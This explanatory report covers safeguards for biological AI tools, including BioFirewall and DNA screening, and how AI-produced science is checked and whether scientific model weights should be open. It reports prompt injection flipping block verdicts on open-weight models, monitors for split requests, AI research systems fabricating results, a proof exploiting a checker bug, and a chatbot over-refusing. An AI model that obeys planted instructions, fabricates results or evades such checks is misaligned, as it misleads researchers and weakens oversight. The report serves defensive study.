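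The low share of models with safeguards exaggerates the problem in one way, because many of these models probably don't need any. A program that predicts how well an enzyme survives in washing powder, for example, is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The share also understates the problem, because Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work. A detailed assessment of 57 leading tools is more useful. It rated 13 of them (23%) as having high potential for misuse, and eight of those 13 were fully open source. It also found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how easy the tool was to obtain, so developers do not seem to have been more careful with the riskier ones.

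### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A model that has seen no examples of a group of viruses should be bad at predicting or generating them, so developers can leave those examples out of the training data. The company EvolutionaryScale did this for the open version of its protein model ESM3. According to the model's documentation, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. The model still learned from 2.78 billion natural proteins.

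Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a similar model for DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes its training on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals, plants and fungi. As a result, according to ScienceBlog, Evo 2 did no better than chance at certain tasks involving these viruses, and when the team tried to make it generate harmful viral proteins, the results were "effectively random".

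The evidence that excluding viruses from training data works also shows that it makes models less useful for medicine. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at the predictions about human viruses that vaccine researchers need. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to predict how the virus might evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. A model trained without viruses would have been less help. Gene therapy may suffer too, because it often uses modified viruses to carry genes into cells.

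Choosing carefully which training data to exclude can reduce this drawback. Evo 2's developers kept viruses that infect only bacteria, some of which doctors may be able to use against infections. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have since used Evo models to design complete genomes for such viruses, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

Exclusion is much weaker for a model with open weights, because anyone can train it further. Researchers have recovered some of the missing abilities this way. One response is weight locking, which alters the released parameters to make further training less effective without otherwise changing how the model works. Chan and colleagues, who helped develop one version, regard it as a supplement to other safeguards. They also warn that a model can pass tests of its output while hazardous information remains detectable in its internal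 activity, so developers should examine both.

Even so, excluding data from an open model's training offers some protection. Anyone who wants the missing ability has to find suitable data and know how to train the model, which is harder than downloading it.

### Screening the designs

If a model runs on its developer's servers, software can check each design before the user receives it. The simplest check compares the design with known hazardous sequences. This is poorly suited to design models, which are often meant to produce proteins unlike any known one. A better check would predict what the protein does.

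*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested this idea on 482 stand-ins for dangerous toxins and 362 harmless proteins. ESM-2, a protein language model, turned each sequence into a list of 1,280 numbers. A simple classifier, trained on other proteins, used these numbers to identify likely toxins. None of the test proteins was closely related to the training proteins, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising near-copies. The table compares the classifier with a similarity search and two general language models.

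| Screen | Toxin stand-ins flagged | Harmless proteins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Function classifier, strict threshold | 72.0% | 1.1% |
| Function classifier, looser threshold | 98.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, counting refusals as flags | 83.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0.3% |

General language models were poor screens here, although they do well at spotting misuse in written requests. Haiku allowed every toxin stand-in, often describing it as a harmless defensive protein. Opus declined to assess 368 of the 482 toxin stand-ins and 24 of the 362 harmless proteins, and most of its apparent success came from those refusals. A small specialised classifier therefore looks much better than a chatbot for guarding a protein model.

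The 72% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 89%, partly because only four harmless proteins scored above the threshold. A slightly different set of harmless proteins could have changed the figure a lot. The classifier may also have used a shortcut, since a version based only on the proportions of each amino acid, not their order, still caught 56.2% of the toxin stand-ins. Ali and colleagues therefore do not claim that recognising function gave their classifier an advantage at the strict threshold.

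Screening takes researchers' time. If a protein engineer generates 10,000 harmless candidates and the screen wrongly flags 1.1% of them, someone has to review those 110 designs or the engineer has to discard them. Reviewers also need enough expertise to judge a protein that nobody has studied.

A good screen is dual-use in the same way as a toxicity predictor, so Chan and colleagues recommend different levels of access to tools that predict biological risk.

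Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that running the model as an online service also lets the host watch for unusual numbers or patterns of queries, and then ask for proof of identity or have a person review the request. But only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database are available solely through a programming interface of this kind.

### Marking designs so they can be traced

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies where a design came from. DNA has several "spellings" for most amino acids, so one way to watermark a gene is to have a program choose among them according to a secret pattern, which leaves the encoded protein unchanged. If the pattern covers 20 places where two spellings are equally common, an unmarked gene would match all of it by chance about once in a million times (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so a match would be strong evidence that the program produced the gene.

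Researchers have proposed two watermarking systems, DNAMark and CentralMark, but Chan and colleagues say nobody has yet validated them in laboratory experiments. It is unclear how well the marks survive changes to the sequence, how often unmarked sequences would appear to be marked, and whether the marked DNA always works as intended. Different DNA sequences for the same protein can change how much of it a cell makes, so a watermark could spoil an experiment without changing the protein.

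Developers can also keep the identifying information outside the DNA, in a digitally signed record of who made the design, with which tool and for what purpose. This leaves the biology unchanged, but the record helps only if it stays with the design.

Neither method stops anyone from making a dangerous protein. Tracing may deter some people and could help investigators after an accident or attack. But a design from a model without watermarking will carry no mark, so a missing mark is not evidence that a sequence is natural or safe.

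### Checking orders for DNA

A design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Most researchers order the DNA from a company. Before the company makes it, software compares the order with a database of sequences linked to toxins and pathogens, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains. A person may then review any close match. This check works whichever model produced the design.

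In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI design tools to produce altered versions of proteins of concern, and found that some DNA screening software did not reliably detect them. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, worked with four DNA companies and makers of screening software to develop and install updates. The updated software detected an average of 97% of the altered proteins most likely to still work.

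This is the strongest evidence for any of the safeguards discussed here, because DNA companies use the software. But 97% is an average across several tools, so some may do worse. Computer predictions, not laboratory tests, determined which altered proteins were likely to work. The figure also measures only sensitivity, not how many harmless orders the updated software flags, and the burden on researchers depends on that number.

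The updates may not stay effective. Chan and colleagues report that Wittmann and co-workers, who evaluated four screening systems in another study, warned that progress in protein design would soon require more robust tools. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, compares the solution to regular security updates for Windows. AI design tools can help by letting defenders create new test cases before an attacker does. The study is a good example of using AI to improve a safeguard without trusting AI with the final decision.

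Updates are easier to write for altered versions of known hazards than for new ones. One expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting which synthetic proteins might become a concern is a significant future challenge. Similarity searches also become less informative as scientists add more relatives of pathogens to reference databases, because a match is then less likely to identify a real hazard. Like CSIS, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want companies to screen for function instead, and they point to FunGCAT, a US intelligence research programme developing software to do this. The results for toxin stand-ins support this approach but suggest that it would still miss some hazards.

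Screening takes up more of a company's budget as DNA gets cheaper. A $10 check would add 2% to a $500 order but 20% to a $50 one. A company that screens carefully could therefore lose customers to one that does not, especially since much US screening is voluntary. Screening also raises confidentiality concerns, because an order may reveal an unpublished drug. The SecureDNA system reduces this problem by comparing an order with a hazard database without revealing the contents of either.

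Each DNA synthesis company sees only its own orders, so Chan and colleagues recommend that companies consider related orders together and share information about suspicious activity. They also want manufacturers to build screening into benchtop synthesisers, small machines that let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it.

### BioFirewall, a screen for genome-editing plans

A company that makes DNA cannot detect some dangers from the sequence alone. In early gene therapy trials for a severe immune deficiency, some children developed leukaemia after the inserted DNA activated a nearby cancer gene. A company making DNA for such a treatment would see the sequence but not where it would be inserted in the patient's genome.

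Ali and colleagues released BioFirewall in August 2026 to check this kind of plan before anyone orders DNA. It covers plans to edit the human genome, including plans written by AI agents, and leaves the screening of pathogen orders to DNA companies. It is therefore concerned with medical accidents and unethical experiments as well as deliberate harm. The screen has five parts:

- Cargo is the DNA that the user wants to insert. BioFirewall checks whether the resulting protein resembles a toxin.
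- Locus is the place in the genome where the change would happen. A place near a cancer gene is riskier.
- Edit type covers the kind of change, such as one that would join two genes into a form that causes cancer.
- Germline covers changes that a person's children could inherit.
- Scale covers the size and number of the changes.

BioFirewall combines the scores from its checks with the formula

risk = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ),

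where *p*ᵢ is the score from check *i* and ∏ means that all the terms are multiplied together. Suppose three checks give scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The combined risk is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.496, or about 0.50. An extra sign of danger can never lower the result, so a very safe score on one check cannot cancel out a bad score on another.

If the scores were independent probabilities, the result would be the chance that at least one of the hazards was real. The scores are not calibrated as probabilities, so a result of 0.50 does not mean a 50% chance of harm. Several low scores can also produce a high combined risk. A plan that scored 0.15 on all five checks would have a combined risk of 0.56, higher than that of the plan in the example.

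BioFirewall then allows the plan, flags it for human review or refuses it. It refuses any plan with a serious enough finding on a single check, whatever the other scores. In a demonstration with six plans, it allowed the insertion of a gene that haemophilia patients lack, flagged the removal of a gene that protects against cancer, and refused a clinical edit to an embryo. It flags plans to remove cancer-related genes instead of refusing them because laboratories often remove such genes from cells to study them.

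What happens next depends on the user's access tier. A declared user has stated an identity that nobody has checked.

| Verdict | Unverified or declared user | Verified or credentialed user |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Released | Released |
| Flag | Held | Sent for human review |
| Refuse | Refused | Refused |

BioFirewall also issues a "design passport", a signed record of the plan, the verdict and the user's tier. If someone changes the verdict afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The software that orders DNA can require a valid passport with an "allow" verdict, so an AI agent cannot simply skip the check. This protection depends on a secret signing key, which the published version keeps in the same process as the screen. Ali and colleagues say a real installation would have to store it separately.

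A session monitor reviews a user's earlier requests to detect small changes that add up to a large one. It caught all 120 test cases, but Ali and colleagues had built those cases to exercise the monitor's detection methods. They describe the result as a check that the methods function, and do not claim that the monitor would catch every attempt to split a plan across requests.

### How well does BioFirewall work?

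BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If these were independent samples of real research, the true refusal rate would probably be no higher than 1.03%, because a higher rate would produce no refusals in 288 plans less than 5% of the time. But 280 of the plans differed only in the gene name, and all 288 came from just three templates. Treating the templates as three independent cases raises the upper limit to 63.2% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). Ali and colleagues report both limits and make no promise about refusals in practice. A plan that is not refused may still have to wait for human review, so the result does not show how much legitimate research BioFirewall would delay.

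The most thorough test of BioFirewall's accuracy was of its locus check. Ali and colleagues tested it on 16,399 genes that were not on the system's list of known cancer genes. Experiments in mice had linked DNA insertion at 3,625 of these genes to tumours. BioFirewall flagged 3,191 genes, of which 1,321 (41%) had been linked to tumours, compared with the 22% expected from choosing at random. It missed nearly two thirds of the linked genes, so a plan that passes the locus check could still be dangerous. The checks on edit type, germline changes and scale use written rules that nobody has tested against medical outcomes.

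The cargo check is less proven than the results for toxin stand-ins might suggest. The classifier that caught 72% of them is not in the released version of BioFirewall, which uses a simpler comparison with 31 reference proteins. All the tests also used stand-ins, which was safer but does not show how well the system would recognise the real proteins of concern.

BioFirewall ignores any text attached to a plan, which is one of its advantages over a language model. Instructions planted in that text changed a block to an approval in at least half of the trials on two open-weight language models, though Claude Opus 4.8 resisted all 22 attempts. Planted instructions cannot change BioFirewall's verdict, which depends only on the plan's structured details, such as the gene and the type of edit.

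But those details have to be right. Another program first converts the user's request into a structured plan, and Ali and colleagues did not test or protect that step. They also did not test the settings an operator might choose, or what a laboratory does after a plan passes. They have connected BioFirewall only to their own design system. If a different system recorded the wrong location for an edit, by mistake or on purpose, BioFirewall could approve a dangerous plan and sign a valid passport for it.

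## Can AI check whether AI-produced science is correct?

A request can pass every safeguard against misuse and still get a wrong answer. AI can help find wrong answers too, but some kinds of check give much stronger evidence than others. The table ranks five of them by how little doubt they leave about what they test.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | A theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem means what its author intended |
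| Rerunning the code on the data | The reported numbers come from this code and data | Whether the data and method are sound |
| Comparison with experiment | A prediction held under the conditions tested | Chance results and other conditions |
| Tracing claims to sources | The source exists and supports the claim | Whether the source is right |
| An AI reader's opinion | A model did or did not notice a problem | Everything the model missed |

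A check lower in the table can matter at least as much as one near the top. Rerunning an analysis can settle where a number came from, but only an experiment can test whether a drug works, even though the experiment's result will be less certain.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematics in a form that software can check. A formal proof is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking, and every proof has to pass it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

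Formal proof checking suits AI-written mathematics because the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. An AI can guess and try thousands of dead ends, and the checker will still reject any proof with a step that does not follow. The proof can also be far longer than anyone could read. Hales recalls that the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, took about 20 person-years to write. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

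On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the count of prime numbers up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper to review. Reading all 17 million lines of code at one line per second would take about 590 eight-hour days.

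Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, describe four checks:

1. The formal statement is correct. Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
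3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, including some in different programming languages. They ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

### What a proof checker cannot tell

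The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, shows how easily the statement and the meaning can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is 3 or more. A careless Lean version might refer to "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, and this version would be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

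That version is false, so no proof of it would pass. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is true in formal logic because there are no even primes above 2. The kernel would accept a proof of it, but the proof would be worthless.

People can check a short statement by reading it, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the trickiest definitions.

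Readers may also assume that a Lean file proves more than it does. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and some of the files prove only an intermediate result.

A correct formal proof does not show that the written proof beside it is correct. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean may replace a faulty step with one that works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, but anyone who learns the method from the written proof could learn something false. The Riemann proof has no written version, so it avoids this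 problem, but mathematicians have to work out the ideas behind it themselves.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a mistake in Lean's kernel. It also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug, though a current version would have rejected it. Lean's creator, de Moura, recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that his team had a fix one hour after the bug report.

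AI has since helped strengthen the checkers. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and a bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

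### Rerunning an analysis

Lean can check a formula in a cancer study, but not whether somebody mixed up the blood samples. For most research, the nearest equivalent to a Lean check is to rerun the code on the original data. This exposes any reported number that the code never produced, which is a real risk given how often AI research systems fabricated or misrepresented something in *SciIntegrity-Bench*. An AI agent can do much of the work, such as installing the software and comparing the new numbers with the published ones. But rerunning the code also repeats its mistakes, such as counting some patients twice.

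Rerunning an analysis requires good provenance, meaning a record of the data, code and model version that produced the result. Some AI products now create this record as they work. Anthropic's *Claude Science beta* describes an app that runs analyses, searches databases and traces every step "from data wrangling to publication". Tracing makes a result auditable if a reader can follow a figure in the paper back to the code and raw data.

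*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, a review by Alnasir (September 2026), explains why AI needs a more detailed record than ordinary software. Suppose a model ranks 10,000 molecules and a laboratory tests the best 50. A conventional record would show which 50 the laboratory tested, but not why it left out the molecule in 51st place. Alnasir argues that when an AI's output changes the course of the research, the record should include:

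- the model and its exact version
- the input it received, and how the software had prepared that input
- the settings, and any estimate of uncertainty
- the rule that turned the output into a decision, such as "test the top 50"
- what happened as a result.

Many scientists share their software in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A container does not identify the training data, the model's weights or the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Even when scientists share all of these, specialised chips may not give exactly the same output twice. If the analysis used a company's model, the company may have withdrawn it before anyone tries to repeat the work. Saved prompts and responses would at least let a reader see what the model answered.

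The software that runs the tools should write this record, because an AI that invents a result could also invent an account of how it got it. Even an accurate record doesn't show that the method was sound.

### Comparison with experiment

A prediction that comes true in the laboratory is better evidence than any amount of rereading, but one success may be luck. In an invented example, an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. An experiment detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly supports 5% of the false ones. It therefore supports 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones, so 64% of its positive results are correct. If the laboratory repeats the experiment on those 125 with fresh samples, about 64 true hypotheses and 2 false ones pass, and 97% of the positive results are correct.

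Repeating experiments becomes more important when AI makes hypotheses easy to generate. A team that tests ten times as many will get ten times as many false positives unless the AI also proposes better hypotheses. Repeating an experiment will not expose a false positive if the same flaw, such as a contaminated chemical, affects both experiments.

Measurements themselves can also be misleading. Proteins are too small to observe directly, so biologists infer their shapes from indirect measurements under artificial conditions. Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum write in *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (2026) that structural biologists have to assume every solved structure is probably wrong in some way. An AI prediction that matches such a structure may share its errors.

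### Finding invented references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools for checking whether references exist. They used 104 references from three documents and had already checked each one by hand. Of these, 33 were invented or had serious faults, such as the wrong authors.

| Tool | Bad references flagged (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
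|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged good references about as often as bad ones, so its flags did not help identify bad ones in this test. The other tools did better, but all of them raised many false alarms. Some misread the reference list in a PDF, and others searched databases that did not include the cited work. The test covered only three documents, and the tools might do better on other layouts.

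Almost a third of the references in the test were bad, but the share in real papers is much lower. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references on arXiv in 2025 were invented. At the rates in the table, if RefChecker checked 10,000 of these references, it would flag about 38 of the 39 invented ones but also about 5,050 good ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

The tools are still useful to an author. In a paper with 40 references, RefChecker might flag 20, and the author could look those up in an hour. A publisher with thousands of papers would need a more accurate first stage, or many more staff.

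A reference can also be real but not support the claim it is cited for. An AI can find the relevant passage quickly, but a person should read the source for any claim that the conclusion depends on.

### AI as a reader

AI can read a paper and list possible mistakes. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built such a checker with GPT-5 for *To Err Is Human*. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, and another tried to remove false alarms. The checker reported 316 mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Members of the research team confirmed 263 of them (83.2%), so about one report in six was wrong. An outside panel might have been stricter.

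To find out how much the checker missed, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five of its own papers. The checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%). Most of the 263 real mistakes it found were minor, but the reviewers judged that 86 could affect a paper's results or how readers understand them.

Other tests give very different detection rates. *FLAWS* (2025) has 713 examples in which an AI inserted an error that undermines one of a paper's main claims. GPT-5 identified only 39.1% of these errors, even with ten guesses per paper. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool, PAT, found 26 of 29 errors (89.7%) that had led to corrections or retractions in mathematics and computer science. A single request to the same underlying model found 55.2%.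 PAT divides a paper into parts, spends more computing time on the hardest ones, and combines the reports.

PAT was tested on only 29 errors, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. Newer models may do better than any of these systems, but a high detection rate is useful only if the false alarms are manageable. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. Someone who runs it ten times may have to sort through about 100 suggestions to find one critical error.

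Google offered PAT, an AI reader, to authors before they submitted papers to two conferences. Only 55.8% of survey respondents at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and 64.8% at ICML, a machine-learning conference, called its feedback mostly or entirely factual. But 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said it had found significant gaps in their theory. STOC reviewers rarely check whole proofs, so some of those gaps might otherwise have been published. Authors can easily discard bad suggestions, so this is one of the safest uses of an AI reader.

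An AI checker's report is much weaker evidence when it lists no errors. Suppose 30% of papers contain a serious error, and a checker finds 60% of these errors and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing in a paper, the chance of a serious error falls from 30% to about 15% (0.12 / 0.82), which is still far too high for a drug trial.

AI readers can also favour text that merely looks right. Jayaram and colleagues found that a model given a single request was more likely to accept complex mathematical claims without scrutiny. In one case, it accepted a false claim that PAT disproved with a counterexample. Polished writing may make this worse. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used papers' readability and formatting to predict whether they would be accepted. An AI trained on such decisions could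 learn to reward style.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also tend to give higher marks to models that resemble them, so a model from the same family as the one that wrote a paper is a poor choice of reviewer. Hiding which model wrote the paper would not solve this, because the judge may respond to the writing or make the same mistakes as the author.

### AI in peer review

Peer review needs help keeping up with submissions. According to Jayaram and colleagues, submissions to three leading AI conferences rose from 23,838 in 2023 to an estimated 73,883 in 2026.

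The best evidence on AI assistance comes from a randomised trial at one of these conferences, ICLR 2025, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). The AI gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. It could suggest making a vague criticism more specific, point to a passage the reviewer had overlooked, or flag an unprofessional remark. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

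The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. The AI judged most of the others to be good enough already. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the AI, because the 26.6% leaves out the selected reviews that received none. Even if nobody revised any of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly led to more revisions.

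It is less clear how much the reviews improved. Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite a study in which length strongly biased people's judgement of reviews.

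The trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors in the papers, and there was little reason to expect that they would, because the AI was not meant to suggest new criticisms. Acceptance rates were 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, too small a difference to rule out chance, and an acceptance rate does not show whether the accepted papers were correct. Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the same conference and found that the reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement of a paper.

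### When researchers stop checking

Some reviewers have used AI to write their entire reviews. Jayaram and colleagues cite an analysis by Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, that classified 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, in violation of conference policies.

Invented references are some of the best evidence that authors have stopped checking too, because authors are responsible for their references and would discover an invented one if they tried to open it. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in 20 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers a year later. Reviewers, who may never have considered it their job to look up references, did not catch them either. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a search of 4,841 papers accepted at another conference, NeurIPS 2025, found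 100 invented references in more than fifty of them, although three to five experts had reviewed each of those papers.

There is less direct evidence about subtler kinds of over-reliance. Aiken and colleagues report that 58% of researchers in a 2025 survey used AI tools in their work, up from 37% the year before, but only 27% thought they had adequate training. At a workshop that their research centre helped to run, scientists worried that people might skip "the thinking step". These concerns are not measurements, but they are plausible, because people have little reason to keep looking for mistakes when a tool is usually right. A journal's disclosure rule can reveal that authors used AI, but not whether they checked its work.

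A laboratory could measure how well its scientists catch errors by planting some, as Bianchi and colleagues did to test their software. Suppose a colleague hides 20 errors in an AI's output, and the scientist who checks it finds 12 of them along with 6 real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the output probably contained about 10 real errors, and about 4 remain.

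### A checklist for one analysis

Suppose a team wants to know whether the activity of a certain gene predicts which cancer patients will respond to a drug. An AI agent analyses blood samples from 100 patients who responded and 100 who did not. It reports that the gene is twice as active in those who responded, and drafts a paper with 40 references. In this invented case, the team might check the work as follows:

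1. **Question.** The agent lists exactly what it compared. A cancer doctor confirms that "responded" means what the team intended, for example that the tumour shrank, not that the patient lived longer.
2. **Data.** Software finds that three patients appear twice. Someone with access to the hospital records decides which entries to keep.
3. **Rerun.** A different computer runs the corrected analysis from the raw data, and the difference falls from 2.0 times to 1.9. The team needs to step in only if the two computers disagree.
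4. **Mathematics.** The agent used a standard statistical test, so there is nothing new to prove. If it had derived its own test, Lean could check the derivation, but a statistician would still have to decide whether the assumptions fit these patients.
5. **Other explanations.** An AI reader from another company points out that one hospital treated 80 of the 100 patients who responded. When the agent compares patients only within the same hospital, the difference falls to 1.2 times. A laboratory technician remembers that this hospital used a different machine, which the data files do not mention.
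6. **References.** A checking tool flags 22 of the 40. A student looks them up and finds one that does not exist. The doctor reads the four papers that matter most to the argument and finds that the draft overstates one of them.
7. **Record.** Software saves the data, code, model versions, prompts and decisions, including the abandoned result of 2.0. A named scientist reviews the record and takes responsibility for the paper.
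8. **Experiment.** The team writes down its prediction, collects samples from new patients and measures them all on one machine. AI can calculate how many patients the study needs, but only the new measurements can show whether the remaining difference is real.

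## Should the weights and data of scientific models be open?

A team that wants to repeat an AI analysis years later needs the model that produced it. If the developer released the weights, the team can keep its own copy, but so can anyone else, and the developer can never take those copies back. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can stop some misuse, but scientists then depend on it for access.

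### The release options

A developer can release a model's code, training data and weights separately, as Carter and Butchello (2026) explain in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. The code sets out the model's design and how it learns, the training data are what it learns from, and the weights are the numbers that training produces. A user who has the code and weights can run the model immediately, but a user who has only the code and data has to train it first. Withholding only the weights therefore gives some protection if training is expensive.

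Developers can also choose how people reach the model. The table compares four options.

| Form of release | What the developer can monitor | What it can correct | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service (a website or programming interface) | Requests and results | The model and its safeguards, for everyone at once | The service, or one person's account |
| Secure environment (users work on the host's computers and cannot download the weights) | Work done inside it | The model and its safeguards, for everyone at once | The environment, or one person's access |
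| Gated download | Who receives a copy, but not how they use it | Future copies | Permission to use the model, but not the copies |
| Open weights | Little more than the number of downloads | Future copies | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

Suppose a developer learns that its model underestimates the toxicity of a group of medicines. On a closed service, the developer can correct the model that day and, if it kept records, warn everyone who received a wrong prediction. After a gated download, it can write to the people who have copies, though some may keep using the old version. After an open release, it can only publish a correction, which some users may not see.

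The same control can hinder research. If a company updates its model, a scientist may be unable to repeat an earlier result. The company can avoid this by keeping old versions available, but it has to pay to run them.

### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 openly, and other scientists adapted its code to design proteins. In May 2024, Nature published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This time DeepMind released neither the code nor the weights. Scientists could use the model only on a website, for non-commercial work, with a limit of ten predictions a day.

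Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to the journal. At the website's limit of ten predictions a day, a test on 1,000 proteins would take more than three months. The website also did not accept new drug-like molecules, so nobody outside the company could test one of the paper's central claims. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program for human readers, but Wankowicz and colleagues expected that turning it into working software would take months.

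Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal weighs many factors, including biosecurity, when it considers publishing without code. A Nature report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* says that DeepMind said it wanted to balance access for research against its business interests, and that its spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using the model to discover drugs. An opinion article, ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, points out that DeepMind never gave biosecurity as its reason.

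GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed the letter. One reader of Retraction Watch disagreed with them, preferring that companies publish their advances with restrictions rather than keep them secret. After about 500 signatures, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code that November and let academics request the weights through a form. *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024) reports that approval took two to three days.

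Other groups were already building equivalents of AlphaFold 3. *Democratizing science*, by Ouyang, describes Boltz-1, a fully open model that MIT researchers released the same year and that companies may also use. Drug Discovery Online (2025) reported that there were several more by November 2025, including a preview of OpenFold3, which aims to reproduce AlphaFold 3 exactly. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* says that three newer models beat the original in the company's own tests. The company sells access to such models, so it has an interest in the result, but it also reports that many earlier claims of this kind failed under independent testing.

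The episode is better evidence of how long a restriction lasts than of whether closed models prevent misuse, because preventing misuse was not DeepMind's aim. Other groups needed only months to build a rival because they could read the published method and download most of the protein structures they needed from a public archive. A developer with private experimental data could probably stay ahead for longer.

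### What scientists gain from openness

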